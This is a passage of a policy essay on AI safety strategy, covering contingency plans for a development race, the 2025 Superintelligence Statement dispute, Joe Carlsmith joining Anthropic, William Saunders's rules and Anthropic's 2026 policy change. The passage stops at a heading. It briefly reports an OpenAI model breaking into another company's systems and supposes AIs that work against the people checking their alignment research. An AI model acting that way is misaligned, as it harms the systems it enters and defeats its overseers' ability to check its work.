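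The objection is also stronger when the plan does little good. If the plan cuts the risk by 10 points and the chance of coordination is 10%, the break-even loss is 15.5 points. Publishing can't lower a 10% chance by that much, so the plan is still worth publishing. The most that publishing can add to the risk by preventing coordination is *p*(*r* − *c*), here 6.8 points. Any plan that cuts the risk by more than that is worth publishing even if it removes any chance of an agreement.

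But 10 points is an enormous benefit. On Greenblatt's original figures, turning a Plan E world into a Plan D world cuts the risk by 30 points. Publishing would need about a one in fifteen chance of causing that change to cut the risk by 2 points on average, and a one in three chance to cut it by 10. Few blog posts could have a one in three chance of creating a competent safety team at a company that would otherwise have had none.

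The break-even loss therefore depends heavily on how people view the technical problem. A halt advocate who thinks almost nothing will help in a race might put the plan's benefit at a tenth of a point. With a 10% chance of coordination, the break-even loss is then about an eighth of a point, which almost any discouraging effect could exceed. A planner who uses Greenblatt's figures of 45% for Plan D and 19% for Plan A, and thinks the plan cuts the risk by 2 points, would get a break-even loss of 7.5 points.

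If publishing a plan also speeds up the race, the extra danger reduces *d*. If that danger is larger than the plan's benefit, *d* is negative, and publishing does net harm even if it doesn't change the chance of an agreement.

Nobody has measured *x*, but *The current bottleneck* contains some evidence that it is small for officials. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, 518 contained "cyber" and one contained "takeover". The word count misses some relevant submissions, since a commenter who had an AI system search for the idea instead of the word found that about 7% raised loss of control or something similar. Still, officials who have never heard of the problem can't have read many contingency plans for it. Company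 staff are much more likely to have read them, and if publishing does harm, most of it probably comes from its effect on those staff.

### Quiet work

Only the benefit that comes from publishing belongs in *d*. Suppose a published plan cuts the risk by 10 points but would have cut it by 8 if sent privately to the right employees. Publishing then adds only 2 points. With a 10% chance of coordination, the break-even loss falls from 15.5 points to 3.1.

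Some researchers do share their work privately first. Evan Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues at Anthropic and published an adapted version about a month later. Any benefit to Anthropic's own research could have come from the internal version alone. Publishing brought the argument to people at other companies and to critics who might find mistakes in it. Publishing a post about how alignment remains unsolved may also raise political will.

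Plans may also help in a crisis. A commenter on *The current bottleneck*, drawing on the economist Milton Friedman, suggested that plans are mostly useful after an upheaval, when governments look for ideas that are already available. The author partly agreed, but replied that in a crisis people pick up plans that already have champions and come from a source decision-makers trust. This gives advocates of an agreement a good reason to publish early, but it should also worry them, because a plan for racing more safely may have better-placed champions than a plan for stopping, including some inside the companies whose advice a frightened government would seek first.

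### When publishing makes coordination likelier

Publishing a plan could quite possibly raise political will, in which case *x* is negative and the supposed cost is a second benefit. AI 2027, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, described a race that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. That attention doesn't show that it raised political will, but a story in which the race kills everyone seems unlikely to make racing look acceptable.

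A contingency plan is less frightening because it offers something to do, but it can still draw attention to the danger. Environmentalists have had a similar argument about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and might weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Green moral hazards* advises the technology's fiercest opponents to use it to draw more attention to the underlying problem. Halt advocates could do the same with Shlegeris's ten insiders, by asking why a company that might cause a catastrophe has only ten people worrying about it.

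Trying a plan can also change minds in a way that reading it doesn't. Nate Soares, who favors a complete shutdown, doubts that AI 2040's preferred option would work as written. But Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the attempt might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut development down. Soares was talking about a plan for international coordination, whereas Shlegeris's insiders would have to get their evidence out despite an employer with strong reasons to keep it secret.

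Economists have begun to model how safety progress affects the incentive to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each can wait for safety research to catch up or press on and risk a disaster. If the hazard is low enough, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down while the other races. Two evenly matched firms then can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If the hazard is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both favor pacing.

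A contingency plan could therefore encourage or discourage racing even if it changed no one's standards. Measures that make a given level of capability less dangerous may make racing more attractive, while research that helps safety catch up sooner gives firms a better reason to wait for it. Many plans, including Shlegeris's, contain both.

At intermediate hazard levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so an influential plan that led both to expect a race might help to start one. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which also models competing firms, similarly finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will quit first. Still,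 an executive probably learns more about a rival's intentions from its latest AI model than from anything a safety researcher publishes.

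## The 2025 dispute over two camps in AI safety

If developers race partly because each expects the others to, a public show of support for stopping might help. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, tried to provide one with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists widely agree that developers will build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. FLI wanted everyone to know how many experts and public figures opposed a rush, and to know that everyone else knew it too.

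The signers were an unusual mix. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, added five Nobel laureates, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a papal adviser on AI. The Statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, soon after the launch, and later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's version of the petition.

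Max Tegmark, FLI's president, reported that he had personally invited the chief executives of all the leading US developers to sign, and that none did. The heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed an earlier statement, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. That one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but didn't ask them to refrain from building anything.

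### Where the division leaves planners

Tegmark thought the missing signatures revealed a split in the AI safety community. Soon after the launch, he described two camps in a post on LessWrong. People in one want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, perhaps because of capitalism or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in the other camp say "don't race", typically because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to lead to human extinction. Tegmark complained that most people, including top decision-makers, had never heard of the distinction and kept asking him whether he was for or against AI.

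He also claimed that the racing camp tends to support voluntary commitments, while the other camp tends to want binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft. This fits some companies better than it fits the people who designed their policies. Evan Hubinger had hoped that RSPs would become law, Paul Christiano had said that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and Holden Karnofsky's ideal was an immediate global pause. Someone who read only their proposals might have put all three in the racing camp.

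People who write contingency plans also risk being placed in the wrong camp. Tegmark describes the racing camp as holding both a forecast, that superintelligence is inevitable, and a recommendation, that the right people should build it first. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt partly share the forecast, since neither expects much coordination soon. They don't share the recommendation, and by Greenblatt's own figures international cooperation is by far the safest option. But a reader who has to sort them into one of two camps will probably put them in the racing camp, because they work on what to do in a race.

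At least one prominent planner, Daniel Kokotajlo, signed the Statement. Kokotajlo, who helped write AI 2027 and AI 2040, called it "basically common sense", though not a detailed policy proposal. Mowshowitz also records that Scott Alexander, another contributor to AI 2040, defended the Statement by arguing that people can first declare what they want and then work out specific plans for getting it. Neither seems to have found it hard to support the Statement while also thinking about how a race might go.

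### The replies

One commenter on Tegmark's post was annoyed that he and others seemed not to understand a third position, which is that people should try for great global coordination but also invest in safety for scenarios where AI development is more rushed, and that a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop unilaterally. A halt advocate can easily accept the safety investment but will find the advice against stopping alone harder to accept, because most developers probably consider themselves relatively responsible.

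Another commenter had once believed in building superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave this up after realizing how hard alignment was. They now worked on alignment mostly to keep the racing camp from killing everyone, because they suspected that efforts to stop the race would fail, though they also took part in those efforts. This is roughly the outlook of a contingency planner, and it doesn't fit either camp.

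The commenter Raemon thought the underlying disagreement was real and important but disliked that Tegmark used his title to ask readers which side they were on. Raemon feared this would turn two loose collections of opinions into groups and make nuanced views harder to hold. The title also did not distinguish people who never want superintelligence from people who want it once it is safe, though someone replied that both would recommend the same thing for now.

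Others thought politeness had hidden a conflict. A commenter who posts as TsviBT said that people should stop treating support for the race as just another view, and compared doing so to saying that the statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer had "a nuanced view". Another welcomed the Statement because it broke up an alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who did not. The 2023 sentence on extinction, for example, let the head of a developer appear to agree with someone who wanted that developer to stop.

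Commenters who worried about polarization pointed to climate change in the United States, where opinions hardened along party lines. Others doubted that this had slowed climate action much worldwide. A closer comparison is the open letter FLI published in March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. According to Mowshowitz, opponents spent years using that letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all of them had demanded a pause. Mowshowitz, who didn't sign the letter, was glad of it at the time but later decided he had been wrong to be. He still signed the 2025 Statement, which he read as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence.

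An OpenAI employee objected to the Statement itself. The employee agreed that AI needs thoughtful regulation but said there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to develop it as opposed to AI in general. The employee thought a prohibition would therefore be hard to implement and would probably lead companies or nations to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety.

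Tegmark answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that campaigners can demand a rule before anyone has drafted it. People rightly called for a ban on child labor, he said, without first defining "child" or "labor". This is a good answer up to a point, since a statement of a few dozen words can't define its terms as a statute would. Dean Ball, a policy writer who thought the Statement counterproductive, replied that child labor is far easier to regulate. Even some supporters disagreed about what they had signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text includes a call for a prohibition.

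The worry about secrecy is more serious, because a ban that nobody can verify might stop only honest developers. But this worry applies to any agreement to slow down, including the ones that planners prefer. It is a reason to work on ways of checking what developers are doing rather than to leave them free to race.

### A dispute about company

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, the alignment pessimist's reply to Tegmark, proposes a different division. People can seek international coordination to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later, or they can try to make the transition go well even if the world is locked in a race. The author thinks each side could reasonably hope the other succeeds. Someone working on a halt might be glad that others are preparing in case it fails, while someone doing that preparation might think a halt would be safer but is unrealistic.

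A commenter replied that the efforts are "somewhat opposed, due to signaling effects". If experts work only on surviving the race, the public may conclude that they consider the risks manageable. People who want to race can then ask why these experts aren't calling for a stop if things are really so bad. This is a short version of the normalization argument. Because it concerns experts who work only on surviving the race, it doesn't apply to a planner who also signs the Statement, since signing is a public call for a stop.

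To explain why more planners don't sign, the author suggests that some people in AI safety want status and have talked themselves into believing that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. When asked to support a halt, these rationalizers find some reason not to. Sincere planners often belong to the same communities, and conformity makes them reluctant too. The author feared that Tegmark's question would make this worse by driving the sincere planners closer to the rationalizers.

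In this version of the normalization argument, colleagues cause the planners' own standards to slip, whereas in the usual version a plan changes what its readers think. If the author is right, keeping contingency plans secret would not help. Planners would need to spend more time with people who want a halt, or at least say publicly what they would prefer. The author offered to spend several hours with any willing planner to find out where they disagreed.

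The argument holds only if rationalizers are common where planners work, they resist a halt, and their reluctance spreads.

The evidence that sincere planners are common is weak. One commenter doubted that any existed, and another reported having talked to a few who seemed sincere. The second commenter also said there was no clear line between honest intellectual disagreement and bias, because the same person can have both in any proportion. The possible biases mentioned in the thread included the desire for wealth, the fear of looking weird in front of friends, the wish to feel in control and an inability to do nothing. A contingency plan would appeal to anyone with the last two, since it gives people something to do. The plan isn't necessarily bad for that reason, and a person who can't bear to do nothing may still do something useful.

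Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI development, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew among the signers was sincere. He was answering people who suspected them of hyping their products or trying to shut out competitors, and he is probably right. But someone who rationalizes successfully is sincere too, so testimony about sincerity doesn't settle much. For the same reason, an accusation of rationalizing is hard to disprove, and people should be slow to make it.

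It is easier to show that company heads resisted a halt, since none of those Tegmark asked signed the Superintelligence Statement. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* notes that Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk had all said roughly that they would slow down if they could or that they wished for more time. The post finds little difference between these casual remarks and the Statement, and calls their insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". A convenient belief can still be true, and an executive might sincerely want more time but reject a prohibition with no end date. Still, someone who wants coordination but thinks it impossible has little to lose by signing a statement in favor of it.

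The spread of reluctance is the least certain of the three because it has several other explanations. One commenter listed reasons a person might honestly oppose a pause: a long pause might become unstable, it might create a stifling bureaucracy, and governments might not take it seriously until they had seen a frightening demonstration. People who already believe these things may seek one another out, in which case their opinions led them to form the community rather than resulting from it.

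Employees might also stay quiet out of fear. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if not for the effect on his career. Tegmark therefore offered to let employees pledge to sign only if five or ten colleagues did the same, which would help if each was waiting for the others. The OpenAI employee who objected to the Statement did not expect any colleague to suffer for signing it, and said that as far as they knew, nobody had suffered for signing a petition in favor of California's SB 1047. But akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the 2026 letter's list from the day of its release, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Some of these people may have wanted privacy for other reasons.

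The same letter fits the idea of conformity fairly well. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it. According to rough figures quoted by Mowshowitz, so did 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. People may find it easier to ask for restraint when their boss does. But Anthropic has also attracted many people who were already worried about AI, and the letter called for much less than the Statement did. It also appeared shortly after an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems, which would have alarmed people regardless of what their friends thought. Working at a company in the race also doesn't stop everyone from speaking out. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, announced that he was leaving because of the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios quoted him as saying, "Neither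 company is acting responsibly."

### Who gets the money

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* gives no figures for its complaint that efforts to survive the race get far more money than efforts to stop it. The claim is probably true if it includes what developers spend on safety. FLI describes itself as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, and has a little over 35 full-time staff. In July 2026, LinkedIn listed 5,567 employees at Anthropic. If one in a hundred worked mainly on safety, they would outnumber FLI's full-time staff, and Anthropic is only one company. Other groups campaign for a halt, but they would have to be much larger than FLI to close the gap.

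The size of the gap depends on what counts as trying to stop the race. The author excludes most AI policy work because, in the author's view, much of it does essentially nothing to reduce extinction risk. In February 2026 FLI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for "commonsense AI safety rules" in the United States. Such rules fall short of a prohibition on superintelligence, so by the author's standard the campaign might not count, even though FLI is the organization behind the Statement.

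If the funding gap is as large as the author thinks, it could justify donating to campaigns for a halt, even for someone who expects more from planning. Suppose that efforts to survive the race get ten times as much money as efforts to stop it, and that for each cause, every doubling of its funding does a fixed amount of good. Doubling the funding for survival then costs ten times as much as doubling the funding for a halt. Even if it did five times as much good, the next dollar would still do twice as much good in a campaign for a halt. This reasoning doesn't justify giving more to a campaign that would backfire, however small its budget.

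The same reasoning can favor contingency plans. A commenter pointed out that people should prepare to some extent for every major possibility and worry most about those nobody is working on. Shlegeris's idea of ten insiders was an attempt to do this. Planning for a careless company could be neglected even though safety research as a whole had far more money than the campaign for a halt.

The gap is also weak evidence about whether social pressure has biased the funders. Technical research costs more than a statement because it needs expensive staff and computers, not just a website and some persistence. The author did not know whether Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, opposed a halt, felt uncomfortable supporting a position so far outside respectable opinion, or had some other reason. Only such discomfort would support the social argument.

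### When both camps signed

The strongest evidence against two fixed camps came nine months after the Statement. Amodei, who had not signed the Statement, signed the July 2026 letter, as did Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI. Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he wrote that failing to have a plan for one would be "negligent". Nate Soares, who had signed the Statement, thought the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. He objected, for example, to its language about realizing AI's potential, when that potential included wiping people out.

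The letter and the Statement set different defaults for what happens if nobody can agree. Under the Statement, developers may not build superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. Under the letter, governments would develop the means of slowing down, but developers would carry on until someone decided to use those means. RSPs work like the letter in this respect. Tegmark was right that people disagree about this and that the disagreement matters. If the danger is uncertain enough, the default could determine whether anyone builds superintelligence.

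But a person's work on contingency plans doesn't show whether they would rather race or stop. Kokotajlo plans for races and signed the Statement, while an employee who has never written a plan may want the race to continue. Contingency planning and the effort to stop the race do compete for money and talent, as any two causes do, and they can send conflicting messages if planners never mention that they would rather stop. Tegmark's division makes that conflict worse by implying that planners have already chosen the race, because a planner who believes this has less reason to sign.

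It also discourages cooperation that halt advocates will need. In September 2026, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint, FLI's executive director, Aguirre, welcomed the calls in *Statement* (2026) but said that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Someone has to work out those solutions, including how to verify that a developer has slowed down and what to do if it hasn't. Several of the people with the most practice at such questions are planners whom a hasty reader of Tegmark's post would count among the racers.

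## Safety researchers who join the developers they criticize

A planner who goes to work for a developer is even easier to mistake for a racer. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy and eventually led a team that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how badly it might go. He wrote at length about AI systems that might seek power, and by 2025 he was finishing a series of essays on how people might solve the alignment problem. That November he joined Anthropic to help write the constitution that describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to think and behave.

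Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a good test of credibility transfer because many people in AI safety admired him and he tried hard to prevent that transfer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained the move, answered objections and listed his disagreements with the company.

### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith thought Anthropic might be the best place for him to help, though he wasn't confident. He believed his background suited him to work on the constitution. He thought an AI could cause a catastrophe by obeying bad instructions, though he granted that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions, however well written. He also wanted to see the industry up close. His essays on alignment were abstract, and he hoped to learn what it would take to put their ideas into practice and what he had missed.

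Carlsmith summarizes the plan as getting lucky or having AIs solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that developers can align superintelligence without rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on weaker AIs to do a huge amount of science under intense commercial and geopolitical pressure. They might struggle to check the AIs' work, and the AIs might be working against them. Carlsmith calls this "nowhere near good enough" and says that thinking it through made him more pessimistic. Buck Shlegeris, by contrast, had grown too comfortable with his plan for Magma, so writing a plan can evidently make its author either more or less worried.

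One objection to joining was that Anthropic does more harm than good. Carlsmith thought it probably does net good, because a leading developer can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and argue credibly for regulation. He thought these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the race, and the world seemed worse when he imagined it without the company. But he noted that this exercise also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, as calling for a pause might.

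Carlsmith thought that a particular person might do good at Anthropic even if the company did net harm. This is true in principle, since an honest accountant can do good at a crooked firm. But the accountant's total effect includes whatever the firm gains from being able to show investors that it employs an honest accountant.

Another objection was that people should work on restraining AI development, and from outside the companies. Carlsmith wants both "capability restraint" (slowing or halting development) and "safety progress" (learning to make advanced AI safe). Many proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, and he would not bet everything on a pause so long that the research hardly mattered. He also thinks employees could promote restraint by helping their companies share evidence of danger. A halt advocate can agree that both kinds of work should continue and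 still want the safety research done outside the companies. But Holly Elmore has complained that outsiders depend on the companies, and until outsiders have guaranteed access to the models, that dependence is a reason for a safety researcher to work inside.

Carlsmith had weaker answers to some other objections. He accepted that joining Anthropic would add to an unhealthy concentration of safety researchers there. He acknowledged that colleagues and company shares might bias him, and later said he would take the shares for now and keep thinking about it. Before joining, he had negotiated his freedom to speak. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he couldn't write as he wished, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

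### The endorsement he did not intend

The last objection on Carlsmith's list was that a safety researcher who joins a company signals too much approval of it, leading people to trust it too much. He thought some of this might be inevitable. He also said that his choice did signal something, since he would have felt less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. He tried to counter the excess trust by writing publicly about what he did not endorse.

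He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies were building would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might well play an important role in that. He believed that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence and that its benefits did not justify the risk of building it with current knowledge. The only viable justification he saw was that someone else might build it anyway. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any of these companies to try. He did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, partly because some rivals seemed determined to continue regardless. But he thought it might one day have to drop out of the race, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

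Few new employees have criticized their employer so harshly. But Carlsmith also said that he would feel no duty to defend Anthropic or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it, so outsiders can't learn much from his silence about any later decision. He also hadn't signed the Superintelligence Statement. When a reader asked why, he replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but wanted to think more about the Statement's demand for strong public support, and that he might still sign. His hesitation is reasonable, but people could have learned his view at a glance from a signature, while his post takes 32 minutes to listen to.

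### Elmore's criticism

Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout. She told Shapira in a 2026 interview that he gave every reason not to join Anthropic and then joined. She thinks that listing the reasons against an act does nothing to excuse it and, if anything, makes it worse, because it shows that Carlsmith, a moral philosopher, knew better. She could not stand to see people congratulate him.

Elmore thinks Carlsmith mostly gave Anthropic reassurance for its staff. In her view, the company has to keep employees convinced that they are on the right side, and the arrival of someone so beloved made many of them feel that they had chosen well. His reservations would do little to prevent this. An employee with the same doubts can see that a careful philosopher shared them and came anyway, so his frankness about them may make the reassurance more effective. Elmore is an outsider and cites no testimony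 from employees, but the idea is plausible, and the staff would certainly have noticed the hire. She also guesses that Carlsmith went because Anthropic was too exciting to miss. Her argument doesn't depend on this, since someone with pure motives could reassure colleagues just as well.

In *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, Elmore quotes the journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who found Carlsmith's reasoning anguished and felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding. Elmore's one-word verdict then made Rorvig wonder whether he had been too forgiving. So for at least one reader, the caveat created sympathy for Carlsmith, and public criticism then reduced it. Sympathy for an employee doesn't amount to trust in the company, but it may make others less reluctant to follow him there.

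Readers of the post disagreed about what to infer. One thought it read like a complete case for not working at Anthropic. Another felt good about the move because they found Carlsmith exceptionally thoughtful and earnest. A third said that many people were unsure how much to trust Anthropic and hoped Carlsmith would help them judge. They may be right to look to him, because a careful person's decision to join a company is some evidence about it. Credibility transfer does harm when people infer more than the evidence supports, or when the employee later passes on good news more readily than bad.

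Shapira suggested that recruits set conditions for joining. He said he would feel guilty working at Anthropic unless it at least let him state on his public profile that he worked there but somebody should stop the company. If enough sought-after candidates insisted on such terms, Anthropic might have to agree. Elmore wished people would do this but doubted a company's promises were worth much. She pointed out that Evan Hubinger had stayed at Anthropic after it dropped commitments he had helped write. Carlsmith's post already came close to meeting Shapira's condition, though a post is much easier to overlook than a profile.

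### When safety work becomes safetywashing

Some critics worry more about safetywashing than about individual consciences. *Beware safety-washing* describes how a company can do this by choosing whatever kind of safety work is convenient, using the word "safety" for something else the public wants, such as politeness, or showing off a safety team to journalists while giving it little power.

Transformer reports a concern that developers could use safety advocates' work in this way while building ever more powerful models. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told the publication that his earlier work on climate policy had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative, citing Exxon's lies about fossil fuels. The comparison with Exxon fits Carlsmith badly, because he said publicly that his employer might help cause human extinction.

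Carlsmith is not a powerless safety researcher, because he helped write a document that Anthropic uses to train Claude. But sincere and influential work can improve a company's reputation as much as sham work can, and perhaps more, because it holds up under scrutiny. A halt advocate can therefore object to the effect of Carlsmith's presence on Anthropic's reputation without accusing anyone of safetywashing.

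### Who hears the caveat

The hire helps Anthropic race only if people notice it, think better of the company because of it, and then do something that helps the company, such as taking a job there, investing or opposing regulation. They must also either miss the caveat or not change their minds because of it.

Most of the people who noticed the post were probably already in AI safety. The copy on Carlsmith's own site shows 50 likes and 4 comments, though this is a crude measure because he also posted it on forums where his critics and admirers gather. Other audiences have encountered him without the post. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith 2026) records a lecture at Yale Law School, which he opened by saying that he worked at Anthropic, had helped write Claude's constitution and was speaking only for himself. This disclaimer separates his opinions from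 his employer's but doesn't indicate that he thinks his employer might help to destroy humanity.

Wider attention to Carlsmith has not necessarily helped Anthropic. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), a Washington Free Beacon article, introduced him to general readers as a philosopher who had helped draft the constitution, then made an issue of his view that there are no objective moral truths. Readers who had never heard of him probably did not come away more confident in the company.

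Informed observers give Anthropic some credit for its hiring. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with hiring people and working to establish a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thought the culture inadequate. Giving this credit looks like a reasonable inference from the evidence, not misplaced trust.

There is better evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it recruit. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026 over the race with OpenAI, had joined earlier that year because of that reputation, according to The State of AI, a news site that drew on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. Halt advocates would predict that such a reputation attracts people who fear the race, as it did Coxon. But he still left, and his departure gave the company's critics a witness who had worked there.

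A reputation for safety may also help a developer raise money. Carlsmith himself thought it plausible that Anthropic had gained credibility with safety-minded people and investors by seeming reluctant to push the most advanced AI further. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to the company's brand. But both were describing the whole company's image, to which any one researcher contributes little.

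Anthropic has also given investors a version of the caveat, in the prospectus for its share offering, which it filed in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies can be liable for what they tell investors, so this warning carries more legal weight than a blog post. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complained that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. An investor could learn from the prospectus that a disaster was possible without learning that someone who helped write Claude's constitution thought the benefits of superintelligence did not justify the risk.

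Anthropic's lobbying on California's SB 1047 is an example of misplaced trust. In 2024, the company successfully argued for removing the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division, a state body that would have advised on the most advanced AI. Saunders wrote in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he would have hoped for better from a policy team whose leader had strongly advocated building government expertise in AI. He thought the team should have tried to improve or replace the body. Saunders's disappointment doesn't show that the leader's record swayed any legislator. None of these cases shows a developer using Carlsmith's name, or an outside plan like Shlegeris's, to recruit, raise money or lobby.

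Worried employees may also affect what a company says. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (quoted in Sloan, *The architecture of a pause*, 2026). Elmore suspects that Anthropic talks about having the option to pause partly to relieve tension among its staff. She means this as a criticism, but if she is right, it also supports Carlsmith's claim that people inside a company can promote restraint. The public may still think Anthropic went further than it did. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), presented a request for an option as a call for a pause.

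### Rules for people who may be wrong

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. He suspects that many people like him would have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first. He hopes that he would have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get one. But he doubts that people in that position can rely on their own estimates of the consequences, because they may be biased, misinformed or manipulated. He thinks they should instead follow rules that hold in many possible worlds, "including worlds in which you are wrong".

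Saunders proposes eight rules. For dangerous decisions, he says people should seek the broadest legitimate authority, include decision-makers with no conflict of interest, and impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests that benefits ten times the harms might be enough, but 1.1 times would not. Anyone in a race should keep checking how close it really is, ask how bad a rival's victory would be, seriously try the alternatives, and write down the conditions for stopping. People should also avoid giving power to anyone they can't hold accountable. He considers leaving the safest default for people who find that they can't uphold their principles, perhaps because their employer withholds information from them or leaves bad decisions uncorrected.

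By Carlsmith's own account, no developer could meet the ten-to-one standard for building superintelligence now. Whether the standard also rules out his taking the job depends on how much risk one more philosopher adds, which may be very little. The rule about writing down conditions is harder for him to satisfy. He said he would leave if he came to think the job was a mistake, but not what Anthropic would have to do to convince him. When a reader asked what should make Anthropic itself drop out of the race, nobody in the thread answered. Someone who leaves these questions until later must answer them among colleagues, while holding company shares. Published conditions would also have made his caveat more useful, because outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic had met them and asked why he was still there.

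Saunders's own career shows a possible drawback of his default. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew to pose a "Critical" risk, one that could endanger humanity as a whole. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such models unless it could first reduce the risk. People outside the company could not have joined that discussion. But OpenAI's chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers, and Saunders eventually lost trust in the leadership and resigned. By the time he wrote his principles, many or all of those who had objected with him had left too, so fewer people remained to object.

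Saunders accepts this kind of loss because, when a failure would be permanent, he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. People who leave can also inform the public if they are free to talk. Saunders had meant to leave fairly quietly until he learned that departing employees could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticized OpenAI. The company later took steps to undo the agreements that made this possible, but only under pressure.

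His advice to people who have not yet joined is milder than Elmore's. He asks them to at least consider the alternatives, because if all the talent goes to the developers, nobody outside will be able to judge what they are doing. Carlsmith did consider the alternatives. One of his main doubts about the move was whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to publish that part of his reasoning.

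## Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety promise that had helped to reassure people who were thinking of working there. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it recommended safeguards for the whole industry but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

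The new policy is a contingency plan. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Unlike Buck Shlegeris, an outsider who wrote about an imaginary company, Anthropic is a leading developer writing about its own conduct, so if any contingency plan can make racing look acceptable, this one should.

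Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the idea of RSPs and is married to Anthropic's president, led the rewrite. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. On the day the new policy was released, he published a defense of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

### What Anthropic still promises

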